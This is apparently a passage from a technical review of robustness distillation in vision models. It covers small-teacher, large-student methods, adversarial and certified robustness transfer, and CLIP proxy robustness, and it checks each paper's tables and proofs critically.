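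The simpler versions also help explain the transfer results. With one head and only the small teacher, accuracy dropped to 83.3% on Tiny-ImageNet and 97.1% on Flowers, slightly worse than after full fine-tuning. Adding the original model as a teacher restored both figures almost completely, but the version with three heads and no teacher did just as well, with 85.4% and 98.8%. So the large model doesn't have to copy the original to transfer well, as long as it isn't also trained to match the small teacher on clean images.

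The supplement reports how often each head-selection rule picks the intended head, which is the clean head for ImageNet and the "unclean" head (trained on augmented images) for shifted images.

| Selection rule | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL term alone | 71% | 69% | 72% | 61% | 63% | 71% |
| Uncertainty alone | 89% | 82% | 71% | 82% | 79% | 83% |
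| Product of the two | 95% | 94% | 89% | 84% | 92% | 94% |

The product works much better on sketches than either term alone, so the two terms must often fail on different images. On ObjectNet, the product is only 2 points better than uncertainty alone.

Choosing the wrong head is often harmless. On ImageNet, using the KL term alone sends an extra 24% of images to the wrong head, but accuracy falls by only 1.5 points. For most of those images, the two heads must give the same answer or both be wrong. Jain and colleagues don't report how accurate each head is when used for every image. If the unclean head alone did nearly as well on clean photographs, users could skip the selection step.

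### Tuning a larger share of the model

The share of parameters that the method tunes shrinks as the student grows:

| Student | Tuned | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2.1 million | 45 million | 4.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.1 million | 88 million | 3.5% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 3.9 million | 102 million | 3.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 4.3 million | 149 million | 2.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 5.6 million | 450 million | 1.2% |

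Jain and colleagues varied this share for an ordinary ResNet-101 with a ResNet-50 as teacher.

| Share tuned | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.5% | 39.2% | 40.1% |
| 5% | 77.4% | 52.9% | 46.5% |
| 10% | 77.2% | 55.1% | 47.7% |
| 20% | 76.4% | 57.2% | 48.8% |
| 25% | 76.2% | 57.4% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 75.9% | 57.5% | 50.1% |

Tuning 5% of the parameters raises accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C by 13.7 points and lowers accuracy on ImageNet by 0.1 points. Tuning 30% raises ImageNet-C accuracy by 18.3 points and lowers ImageNet accuracy by 1.6, so the first 5% brings three quarters of the gain with a sixteenth of the loss. Tuning more than 20% barely helps on ImageNet-C, though accuracy on ImageNet-R still rises by 1.3 points between 20% and 30%.

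Little of the initial jump seems to come from the teacher. The untuned model scores 39.2% on ImageNet-C. In a separate test with the same kind of student, training the usual 4.7% of parameters on augmented images without distillation raised this to 53.8%, and adding a ResNet-34 teacher raised it to 55.3%. About nine tenths of the improvement therefore came without a teacher.

These absolute figures are worth treating with caution because the paper's tables don't fully agree. In a comparison of ways to train the teacher, the same pair of networks scored 78.9% on ImageNet, 56.1% on ImageNet-C and 49.8% on ImageNet-R. That ImageNet score is higher than any in the table above, including the untuned model's. The two experiments probably used different starting weights or settings.

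The trade-off may also differ for CLIP, which starts at 60.6% on ImageNet-C instead of 39.2% and has more general ability to lose. Jain and colleagues don't report the experiment for a CLIP model, or how the share of the model tuned affects transfer accuracy.

### Six teachers for one student

In another experiment, Jain and colleagues kept CLIP ViT-B/16 as the student and tried different teachers. The last column compares each result with the student's 55.1% without distillation.

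| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher, ImageNet-C | Student, ImageNet-C | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 11 million | 55.7% | 54.3% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23 million | 57.6% | 56.9% | +1.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 58.7% | 57.2% | +2.1 |
| ViT-Small | 48 million | 60.9% | 57.4% | +2.3 |
| ResNet-152 (printed as "RN-151") | 60 million | 62.4% | 59.7% | +4.6 |
| ViT-Base | 88 million | 63.2% | 62.5% | +7.4 |

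A more robust teacher always produced a more robust student. The weakest teacher was slightly more robust than the student trained without distillation, but the student it taught was less robust than that undistilled student. A teacher probably has to be clearly more robust than the undistilled student to be useful, although a difference of 0.8 points could also be chance, since the supplement doesn't report the spread over repeated runs.

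Jain's group point out that switching to the next better teacher usually raised the student's accuracy by more than the teacher's. This holds for three of the five steps. One exception is the step from ResNet-101 to ViT-Small, where the teacher's accuracy rose by 2.2 points and the student's by only 0.2. From the first row to the last, the student gained 8.2 points and the teacher 7.5. The more robust teachers are also larger, so the table doesn't separate the effect of robustness from that of size.

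The student scored below its teacher in every row of this table. For ImageNet-C alone, the ViT-Base teacher is the better choice, because it is more robust than its student and has 88 million parameters instead of 149 million. The larger student is worth tuning for its accuracy on other shifts and its usefulness for new tasks. In the main test, however, the ViT-L/14 student passed its teacher on ImageNet-C, with 64.9% against 63.2%, if the ViT-B/16 there is the ViT-Base in this table.

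How the teacher was made robust mattered less than the choice of network. Jain and colleagues tried four augmentation schemes on a ResNet-50 teacher. The ResNet-101 student's accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 55.2% with AugMix alone to 57.1% with AugMix and PixMix, a newer technique. The standard combination of AugMix and DeepAugment gave 56.1%.

The ranking of teachers can also depend on the test. ImageNet-P contains sequences of images that change slightly from frame to frame, and the flip rate measures how often the predicted class changes within a sequence, relative to AlexNet. The ViT-Small and ResNet-101 teachers are similar in size and had similar flip rates (33.4 and 34.6), but according to the supplement, the predictions of CLIP students taught by the ViT-Small became noticeably steadier.

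### The zero-shot version and a probable misprint

Jain and colleagues also tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet with the zero-shot version of the method and tested the model on other datasets without further training. "Partial tuning" in this table means training the same number of layers on augmented images, with one head and no teacher. The average covers 11 test sets: the six shifts from the main test and the five sets in the columns from Cars to ObjectNet-C. ObjectNet-C is ObjectNet with ImageNet-C's corruptions added.

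| Method | Average | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | Cars | Flowers | CIFAR-100 | SUN397 | ObjectNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.1% | 77.2% | 60.6% | 78.8% | 78.3% | 77.5% | 68.4% | 52.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 70.0% | 78.2% | 53.3% | 76.3% | 76.8% | 77.1% | 67.2% | 51.5% |
| Partial tuning | 71.8% | 77.9% | 62.3% | 77.2% | 77.9% | 77.3% | 67.9% | 54.3% |
| Small robust teacher, as printed | 73.6% | 74.6% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 69.3% | 58.2% |

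The last row's entries for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C are almost certainly wrong. If they were right, the method would beat partial tuning on ImageNet-C by 16.6 points, but Jain's group report a largest gain of 4.5 points, on that same dataset. The 11 printed entries also average 74.3%, not 73.6%.

The likely values are 78.9% for ImageNet-A and 66.8% for ImageNet-C, which would resolve both problems. A gain of 4.5 points over 62.3% gives 66.8% for ImageNet-C. For the row to average 73.6%, ImageNet-A must then be between 78.7% and 79.7%, and the 78.9% printed one column to the right falls in that range. These values come from arithmetic on the surrounding numbers, not from a correction by the researchers, but it would be a mistake to quote 78.9% as the method's accuracy on ImageNet-C.

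Full fine-tuning scored 77.1% on ImageNet-V2 and the method scored 76.8%, so the claim that the method is best under every distribution shift is not quite right.

On Cars, Flowers, CIFAR-100 and SUN397, the method changed the original's accuracy by +0.1, −0.2, +0.1 and +0.9 points, so it kept CLIP's zero-shot ability but hardly improved it. Full fine-tuning lost 0.4 to 2.5 points on the same datasets, and partial tuning lost 0.2 to 1.6. The one large gain, 6.0 points, came on ObjectNet-C, which has the kind of corruptions that the augmented training images are meant to prepare a model for. Many of ObjectNet's classes also occur in ImageNet, so this gain is weak evidence of robustness on unfamiliar classes. Corrupted flower or car images would have tested that directly.

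### Students other than CLIP

Jain and colleagues repeated the main test on a ViT-L/14 without a text encoder, using a ViT-Small teacher:

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Average of six shifts | Training cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.8% | 51.5% | 52.3% | 2,200 ms |
| WiSE-FT, encoder and classifier | 83.6% | 55.1% | 58.9% | 3,400 ms |
| One head, both teachers | 82.2% | 53.2% | 55.4% | 550 ms |
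| Small robust teacher | 82.7% | 58.3% | 59.7% | 700 ms |

The pattern is much the same. The method leads WiSE-FT by 0.8 points, mostly because of a 3.2-point lead on ImageNet-C. Without that dataset, the lead is 0.3 points. Separate heads mattered more than in CLIP, scoring over 4 points higher than the single-head version.

The method also beat partial tuning on smaller CLIP encoders, by at least 2.5 points on ImageNet-C and usually by about 2 on ImageNet-R. The gains were similar for two other image-text models, LiT and UniCL. The method worked about as well when the teacher and student came from different architectural families. For example, results for a CLIP ResNet-50 differed by less than 0.3 points between a ResNet-101 teacher and a ViT-Small teacher.

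### Limits and later work

Jain's group did not attack the tuned models, so the results don't measure adversarial robustness. They also acknowledge having no theory of why the method works. The largest student has 450 million parameters, and the experiments don't show whether a teacher of this size could help a model many times larger.

A handful of searches of preprints and the web up to October 2026 found no replication or direct follow-up. They did not cover citation indexes or code repositories, so one may exist. For now, the accuracy figures, costs and comparison with WiSE-FT all rest on the 2023 paper and its supplement.

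*Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023) supports the basic premise. It reports that any robust teacher could pass on robustness in its experiments, even a ResNet-50 whose only robustness training was AugMix. However, it doesn't show that such a modest teacher can improve a large pretrained model without damaging it.

The closest later study comes from Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*. They don't cite the 2023 paper and use a different kind of distillation. Their student trains on clean images from its own dataset, with the loss

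L = α · L_task + (1 − α) · (1 − CKA)

Here CKA compares the teacher's and the student's features for the same batch of images, so the two networks don't need to share a list of classes. They would need to if the student copied the teacher's predictions.

In one experiment, Pogoncheff and Beyeler used a MobileNetV2 trained to classify corrupted CIFAR-10 images as the teacher for students trained on TinyImageNet. The largest student, a ResNet-152, was 25 times the teacher's size. For that student, the teacher closed only 22.4% of the gap between an ordinary ResNet-152 and one trained directly on corrupted images.

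Their students were classifiers of small images, without CLIP's broad pretraining or zero-shot ability. The study makes it more believable that a small network can make a much larger one more robust, but it doesn't test the 2023 paper's more distinctive claim, that the large model can become more robust and keep its other abilities.

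## Which teachers pass on their robustness

Jain and colleagues tried six teachers on CLIP ViT-B/16. The teachers had been trained to handle corrupted images, and the more robust ones always produced more robust students. This pattern does not hold for adversarial perturbations, where a very robust teacher can leave its student less robust than adversarial training without a teacher would.

### From a large teacher to a small student

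Most work on robust distillation aims to compress a model. Small networks gain less from adversarial training than large ones, so in 2020 Goldblum and colleagues let a large, adversarially trained network teach a small one. Their method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), has the loss

L = (1 − λ) · CE(y, q(x)) + λ · T² · KL( p(x) ‖ q(z) )

Here p is the teacher's prediction on the clean image x, and q is the student's prediction on z, an attacked version of x generated against the student at each step. Training pushes q to match p. Researchers often set λ to 1, and the labels are then used only to generate the attack.

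*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) describes several later versions. RSLAD uses the teacher's soft predictions to generate the attack. AdaAD looks for perturbations on which student and teacher disagree most. IAD gives the teacher less weight on attacked images where its answers seem unreliable.

Discrete adversarial distillation, from the 2023 paper *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, also transfers robustness from a large teacher, in this case CLIP, but it targets distribution shift. It uses an adversarial attack only to produce useful training images. The method perturbs an image to fool CLIP, then passes the result through a VQGAN, a network that rebuilds images from a fixed dictionary of visual elements. This step removes most of the faint pixel noise and leaves more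 visible changes. The student then learns from CLIP's predictions on the rebuilt images.

### From a small teacher to a large student

Adversarial training costs more the larger the model is. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, proposed to pay that cost once, on a small network. The larger network then trains on clean images only and learns to reproduce the small one's features:

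L = λ · CE(y, q(x)) + D( g_S(x), g_T(x) )

The functions g_S and g_T give the student's and the teacher's features just before the final classifier, and D is a distance based on cosine similarity. If the two feature vectors differ in length, an extra layer in one of the networks makes their lengths match.

The main test used a ResNet-50 student on CIFAR-10. The attack was AutoAttack's version of PGD, with 50 steps, ten restarts and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

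| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.5% | 48.4% | 30.1 hours |
| A faster version of it | 83.7% | 50.5% | 3.2 hours |
| Matching a VGG11's features | 76.2% | 49.3% | 30 minutes |
| Matching a ResNet-18's features | 80.3% | 48.7% | 32 minutes |

The student is about as robust as one trained on attacked images, but its clean accuracy is 5 to 9 points lower than with standard adversarial training. The times in the last two rows exclude the teacher. With the teacher included, Vaishnavi and colleagues report speed-ups of 17.5 over the first row and 2.7 over the second. These can't refer to the same total time, because the two rows differ by a factor of 9.4 and the speed-ups by only about 6.5, but the transfer is faster in both comparisons.

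In a test with a different budget (a Euclidean distance of 1.0), students were far more robust when they matched the teacher's features than when they copied its softened predictions on clean images. Matching features gave 47.2% accuracy under attack with a VGG11 teacher and 46.2% with a ResNet-18 teacher, while copying predictions gave 20.9% and 2.8%. Goldblum and colleagues had earlier reported more encouraging results for plain distillation, which Vaishnavi and colleagues traced to the attack. The student trains at a temperature of 30, which makes its raw scores very large, so an attack that applies the softmax at the usual temperature of 1 has almost no gradient to follow. Dividing the scores by 30 restores the gradient without changing any predicted class, and most of the apparent robustness disappears.

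Three pairs of networks served in both directions, which allows a rough comparison. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 taught by a VGG11 reached 47.2%, but a VGG11 taught by a ResNet-50 reached only 23.7%, although VGG11 gets about 48% when it goes through adversarial training itself. The difference was smaller between two ResNets, with 46.2% for a ResNet-50 taught by a ResNet-18 and 40.6% the other way round. On Restricted-ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, the figures were:

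| Teacher | Student | Student under attack | Same network after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (simpler) | ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | AlexNet | 51.7% | 75.2% |

Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that a simple network has trouble learning the features that a complex one relies on. Transfer from small to large loses less, but still 16 points here. The ResNet-50 was even less robust than an adversarially trained AlexNet, which was presumably its teacher. If someone has the resources to train the large network on attacked images, a small teacher is a poor substitute on this dataset.

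Attacks can only show that a model is no more robust than a certain figure. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, applied the same idea to certified robustness, which provides a guarantee. Their models use randomised smoothing. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the most frequent class wins. If that class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

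R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

can change the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is 0.32. With 99% and 1%, it is 0.58. In practice the probabilities come from a finite sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

To transfer this property, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on the same noisy image. The loss is the distance ‖p(x + n) − q(x + n)‖, where n is the noise. If the two models agree on noisy images, their votes and radii also match. This argument holds even if the teacher is no larger than the student.

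Vaishnavi and colleagues used a ResNet-20 as the teacher for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Training both took 10.07 hours, compared with 18.98 hours for training the ResNet-110 directly with SmoothMix, the best method at the time. The ResNet-110's average certified radius was 0.540 with the teacher and 0.550 with direct training. The researchers repeated the test with two other ways of training the teacher, and then on ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 as teacher and a ResNet-50 as student. The table gives average certified radii.

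| Dataset | Teacher's training | Teacher | Student | Larger network trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 0.531 | 0.519 | 0.547 |
| CIFAR-10 | MACER | 0.507 | 0.528 | 0.531 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothMix | 0.522 | 0.540 | 0.550 |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.820 |
| ImageNet | MACER | 0.574 | 0.576 | 0.653 |
| ImageNet | SmoothMix | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.799 |

On ImageNet, the students match their teachers but fall well short of what the larger network could have achieved, though these figures come from only 500 test images. On CIFAR-10, the most robust teacher, trained with SmoothAdv, produced the least robust student. The paper's text describes the MACER student as the least robust, but its table lists 0.528 for that student and 0.519 for the SmoothAdv student.

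Both methods appeared in 2022, so the claim Jain and colleagues made in 2023, that they were the first to make a large model robust with a small teacher, needs qualifying. Their work still differs in that its student was a large pretrained model, while the 2022 students started from random weights and had no zero-shot or transfer abilities to preserve.

### Why a more robust teacher can teach worse

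Lee and Chung used public models from the RobustBench leaderboard to teach a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The models below are named after their first authors. WRN-34-10 is a wide residual network with 34 layers and ten times the usual width. Accuracies are measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Teacher | Architecture | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student's drop after its best epoch | Share of transferable images |
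|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | WRN-34-10 | 56.9% | 52.2% | 0.2 | 98% |
| Rebuffi | WRN-70-16 | 64.2% | 50.9% | 0.2 | 68% |
| Bartoldson | WRN-94-16 | 73.7% | 44.1% | 5.4 | 20% |
| Gowal | WRN-28-10 | 63.4% | 41.1% | 7.0 | 15% |

The most robust teacher produced a student that scored 8 points lower than the least robust teacher's student. The same student scored 46.5% when trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that needs no teacher, and two of the four teachers produced students that scored lower than that.

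The two bad cases in the table have robust overfitting in common. During training, the student's accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images, but on test images it peaks and then falls. The fifth column shows the size of that fall, measured with 20-step PGD. The usual explanation had been that the teacher is too large for the student to imitate, but in the table the smallest teacher has the worst student and a 70-layer network has a good one.

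The last column gives Lee and Chung's own explanation. An image is transferable if an attack aimed at the student also disturbs the teacher. More exactly, let z_S be the image attacked to fool the student and z_T the same image attacked to fool the teacher. The image counts as transferable if

KL( p(z_S) ‖ p(x) ) ≥ KL( p(z_S) ‖ p(z_T) )

so the student's attack has to move the teacher's prediction closer to where its own attack would put it than to where it started. Suppose a teacher is 95% sure that a clean picture shows a dog rather than a cat, and 60% sure under its own attack. If the student's attack brings it down to 70%, the two divergences are 0.32 and 0.02, and the image is transferable. If the teacher remains 93% sure, they are 0.004 and 0.29, and it isn't.

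A teacher that the student's attacks can disturb is useful because its confidence drops on the attacked images, which gives the student a softer target. The teacher can still classify these images correctly, as in the example at 70%. If the teacher remains almost certain, the student is trained to make near-certain predictions on images it has trouble classifying, which is hardly different from training on plain labels.

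An experiment by Lee and Chung supports the part of this explanation that concerns confidence. They mixed the true labels into the Rebuffi teacher's predictions. As the proportion of true label increased, predictions on attacked images varied more between students trained on different samples of the data, and this variation was associated with overfitting. The evidence that transferable images are themselves the main factor is weaker. With the Bartoldson teacher, removing all of them from the training set lowered the student's accuracy under AutoAttack only from 44.4% to 43.1%.

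Their remedy, SAAD, weights each training image by the entropy of the teacher's prediction for z_S. A prediction of 60%, 30% and 10% has an entropy of 0.90, and one of 95%, 4% and 1% has 0.22, so the first image counts about four times as much. SAAD raised the student's accuracy from 44.9% to 50.3% with the Bartoldson teacher and from 44.8% to 50.4% with Gowal's. It made almost no difference (52.6% to 52.7%) with a larger model by Chen, which already worked well as a teacher and has an accuracy of 57.7% itself. Even with SAAD, the teacher at 73.7% remained a worse choice than Chen's, which is 16 points less robust.

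### Certainty about images that the student cannot learn

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), a second paper from the same pair, offers a theory of why certainty does harm. It starts from the observation that a given architecture misclassifies some training images under attack however it is trained. Lee and Chung trained 60 models on CIFAR-10 for each of four architectures, using six methods with ten random seeds each. Two of the methods were forms of adversarial training, and the other four were ARD with the teachers in the table above. They took each model at the epoch with the best robust accuracy on test images, and called a training image unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 models misclassified it under a 10-step PGD attack. Of the 50,000 training images, 8,979 were unlearnable for MobileNet-V2, a small network for phones, and 1,559 for WRN-34-10,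 the largest of the four.

The theory covers a two-layer student and a two-class task. Each input consists of several patches, one with the signal and the others with random noise. In most training images the signal is a feature the student can learn, but in a few it is another feature that the student cannot represent. Teachers of both kinds have learned the first feature, but only the "bad" teacher has also learned the second.

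How much an image pulls on the student follows from the distillation loss. Let t be the probability that the teacher gives the correct class for the clean image, and s the probability that the student gives it for the attacked one. The derivative of the loss with respect to the student's score for the correct class is

s − t

Take an image whose signal the student can't represent, so that s starts at 0.5:

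| Teacher | t | s − t | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the second feature | 0.99 | −0.49 | A strong push towards the correct class |
| Does not know it | 0.50 | 0 | No push |

With the first teacher, training keeps pushing the student until it is nearly certain too. The student can't detect the real signal, so it can only become that certain by memorising the noise in that image. This doesn't lower training accuracy, but attackers can then outweigh the feature that the student learned properly by adding a pattern similar to the memorised noise to a new image.

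Lee and Chung prove that, under their assumptions, the student learns the first feature with either teacher. With the uncertain teacher, the student's error under attack on images carrying that feature goes to zero. With the certain teacher, it stays close to one half or more, which for two classes is no better than guessing. Adversarial training on plain labels leads to the same outcome as training with the certain teacher, because labels carry no uncertainty about any image. The certain teacher is "bad" only for training this student, since it is the better classifier of the two.

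The theorems make narrow assumptions. They assume that the attacks used in training change only the signal patch, and that the number of unlearnable images grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's dimension. That number must therefore be tiny, but a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has 5,217 such images. The theorems show that the mechanism is possible, but experiments have to establish whether it operates in ordinary networks.

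In one experiment, Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training. The network still fitted nearly all of these images, and its accuracy on test images rose and fell almost exactly as it had with the correct labels, so what it learned from them had little to do with what they show. When they shuffled the labels of the same number of learnable images, robust accuracy fell severely. In another test, they replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones. Overfitting grew with the share of unlearnable images under adversarial training and under the Gowal teacher, but the Chen teacher's student stayed stable.

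The practical advice is to choose a teacher with high entropy on the unlearnable images. A single adversarially trained model is enough to identify them approximately. Across 19 public teachers, this entropy rose with the robustness of the student, while the teacher's own robustness was negatively correlated with it. The paper compares two of the teachers in detail, with five distillation methods each:

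| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Teacher, AutoAttack | Students, AutoAttack (average) | Students, 20-step PGD at the end | Drop from the best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 66.1% | 40.7% | 42.5% | 7.2 |
| 1.882 | 57.7% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 0.5 |

Overfitting doesn't explain the whole gap. If the drops refer to the same PGD attack, the students' accuracies at their best epochs were about 49.7% and 55.5%. Stopping at those epochs would then have reduced the gap from 12.5 points to about 6, and the rest must have another cause. Also, in the theory, the teacher's certainty about clean images causes the harm, but the advice is based on its entropy on attacked images. Most teachers that are certain about clean images are probably also certain about attacked ones.

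Certainty seems to matter regardless of its source. In one test, the teacher was an earlier ResNet-18 with the same architecture as the student, so it had no features that the student lacked. This teacher reduced overfitting when taken from its best epoch, but made it worse when taken from its last epoch, after the teacher itself had overfitted.

A larger student should be harmed less by a confident teacher, because fewer images are too hard for it. This is an inference from the counts, and testing it would require comparing confident and uncertain teachers on large students. The counts also support it less than they seem to. The middle columns below give the images that every model trained with one method got wrong.

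| Student | Adversarial training, no teacher | Chen teacher | All 60 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 13,898 | 11,926 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 8,360 | 10,464 | 5,217 |
| WRN-28-10 | 2,816 | 9,744 | 1,697 |
| WRN-34-10 | 2,608 | 9,682 | 1,559 |

From the smallest network to the largest, the number falls by four fifths without a teacher but by only a fifth with the Chen teacher. These are training images, so a large network can get one right by memorising it, and a teacher that discourages memorising leaves more of them wrong. Lee and Chung chose the epoch with the best test accuracy to keep memorisation out of the counts, but some memorisation may have begun by then. Part of the fall in the last column could reflect a greater capacity to memorise, which would not protect a large student.

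The theory is mildly encouraging for a small teacher with a large student. The teacher is unlikely to rely on robust features that the student can't represent, so that source of harmful certainty should be rare. The teacher could still be overconfident on images it has memorised, as the last-epoch ResNet-18 was.

### An ordinary CLIP as the teacher

All the teachers so far had to be made robust first, which takes a lot of computation for a model like CLIP. In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (January 2026) propose skipping that step. They noticed that an attack on one CLIP model often fails against another with a different image encoder. On images altered by up to 1/255 to fool other CLIP models, the accuracy of the ViT-B/32 version fell by no more than 20% on several datasets. Even with alterations of up to 4/255 and 8/255, other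 CLIP models kept at least three quarters of their clean accuracy on images made to fool ViT-B/32.

They call this proxy adversarial robustness. An attacker who targets the teacher directly will still defeat it. But in distillation the attacks target the student, so the teacher can still supply good answers. In PMG-AFT, by contrast, an attack on the student may also fool the teacher.

The method, heterogeneous proxy transfer, uses CLIP ViT-B/16 to teach CLIP ViT-B/32. With p as the teacher's prediction and q as the student's, it has two stages:

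1. A warm-up with the very low learning rate of 0.00005 minimises KL( q(z) ‖ p(x) ), so the teacher receives the clean image. After each epoch k, the method updates a running average of the weights, θ̄ₖ = 0.9 · θ̄ₖ₋₁ + 0.1 · θₖ, which starts from the original CLIP.
2. The main stage, with a learning rate 1,000 times higher, minimises KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ), so both models receive the attacked image. From the second epoch on, each epoch begins from the midpoint between the current weights and the average saved in the warm-up.

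The second stage repeats WiSE-FT-style weight averaging during training. Suppose each epoch moves the weights by the same distance D in the same direction. Ten epochs would normally carry them 10D from their starting point. If the saved average lies at that starting point, averaging halves the distance between epochs. The first epoch then ends at D, the second goes from 0.5D to 1.5D, and the third goes from 0.75D to 1.75D. The distance stays below 2D however long training continues.

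Fu and colleagues tuned the student on TinyImageNet, which is also one of the 16 datasets in their reported averages. The attack budget is 1/255, and their "AutoAttack" includes only two of the four attacks in the standard version.

| Method | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack (two attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.88% | 17.38% | 1.74% |
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% | |
| PMG-AFT | 55.18% | 29.95% | 5.58% |
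| Proxy transfer | 57.75% | 35.16% | 11.43% |

The method keeps most of CLIP's clean accuracy on average, but the loss varies by dataset. Accuracy on flower species, for example, falls from 65.7% to 50.1%. The 35.16% accuracy under attack is misleading because the PGD attack is weak, leaving even the undefended model at 17.38%. On the tumour dataset PCAM, PGD doesn't lower the tuned model's accuracy at all (58.14% on clean images, 58.15% under attack), while AutoAttack lowers it to 0.87%.

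Half of the 11.43% comes from CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two datasets with ten broad classes each. On TinyImageNet, the dataset used for tuning, accuracy under AutoAttack is 2.3%. The code builds on Wang and colleagues' code, which had a PGD attack that was weak in the same way, so the student probably trained against weak attacks too. The method beats PMG-AFT in the same setup. But other groups have measured over 25% for plain TeCoA under AutoAttack at this budget, so the evidence doesn't show that an ordinary CLIP can replace a robust teacher.

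Fu and colleagues also report an "adaptive" attack, one designed with the defence in mind. It follows the gradients of both the student and the teacher, and leaves the student with 42.48%. An adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as a standard one, but this one does less than the plain PGD attack, which leaves 35.16%. This is probably because the teacher plays no part after training, so an attacker only has to fool the student, and steps taken to fool the teacher as well are partly wasted. The 42.48% is therefore not further evidence that the defence works.

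Some comparisons between teachers are still informative, though they too rest on 10-step PGD. When the ViT-B/16 teacher first went through adversarial fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, its student scored higher on TinyImageNet under attack (51.9% instead of 31.3%), but the student's average on nine other datasets fell from 43.2% to 25.6%. The teacher had specialised in TinyImageNet and passed that specialisation on. For a student that has to remain general, the teacher's breadth seems to matter as well as its robustness.

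Distillation from the ordinary ViT-B/16 still required training on attacked images. With clean images alone, the student's accuracy under PGD was 11.7%, below that of the original CLIP. Representation matching does not need attacked images because its teacher's features are already robust.

These findings seem to conflict with the work on transferable images. Lee and Chung found that students did badly when their attacks hardly disturbed the teacher, yet Fu and colleagues choose a teacher that such attacks hardly disturb. Differences in training may explain some of the conflict. Lee and Chung's students trained from scratch for many epochs at 8/255, long enough to memorise noise, while CLIP's fine-tuning lasted ten epochs with frequent returns towards the original weights. A CLIP teacher may also be less certain about its classes than the overconfident CIFAR-10 models. These explanations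 are guesses, because neither group measured what the other did.

It is also unclear why CLIP models resist each other's attacks. A difference in architecture alone doesn't explain it, because when Fu and colleagues attacked a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, the resulting images also reduced a VGG16's accuracy from 93.0% to 14.6%. They conjecture that training image and text encoders together lets CLIP models develop in more varied ways. Weak attacks may also be part of the reason, since perturbations that barely fool their own target are less likely to fool another model.

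The paper's theoretical justification does not hold. It bounds the student's error by its distance from the teacher plus the teacher's own error, which requires the loss to satisfy the triangle inequality, L(A, C) ≤ L(A, B) + L(B, C). Fu and colleagues state that KL divergence and cross-entropy do so because they are convex. Three simple distributions show otherwise. For A = (0.5, 0.5), B = (0.25, 0.75) and C = (0.01, 0.99),

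KL(A ‖ C) = 1.61, but KL(A ‖ B) + KL(B ‖ C) = 0.14 + 0.60 = 0.74

Cross-entropy violates the inequality on the same three, with 2.31 on the left side and 2.00 on the right. Averaging over many images doesn't restore it, since every image could produce these same values. A student can therefore be close to its teacher, and the teacher close to the truth, while the student's loss is more than twice the bound.

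## When a student outperforms a weaker teacher

When Jain and colleagues taught one CLIP model with six different small teachers, the student scored below its teacher on corrupted images every time. The same year, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reported a more hopeful result for large pretrained language models tuned on labels from much smaller ones. The large models usually ended up more accurate than the models that had labelled their data. Burns and colleagues studied this effect as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, but it also bears on how much a large model can gain from a small robust teacher.

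Whether such training has worked depends on what the student is compared with. The accuracies in this table are invented:

| Case | Student before | Teacher | Student after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 62% | Better than before, worse than the teacher |
| B | 50% | 70% | 70% | Matches the teacher |
| C | 50% | 70% | 76% | Surpasses the teacher |
| D | 75% | 60% | 68% | Surpasses the teacher, but worse than before |

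Case A can still be useful if the student has other abilities that the teacher lacks. Case D is easy to mistake for a success because many papers report only the teacher's score and the student's final score. It would even meet the definition in *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a theoretical study of linear regression, because that definition requires only that the student's error be lower than the teacher's.

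### The 2023 experiment

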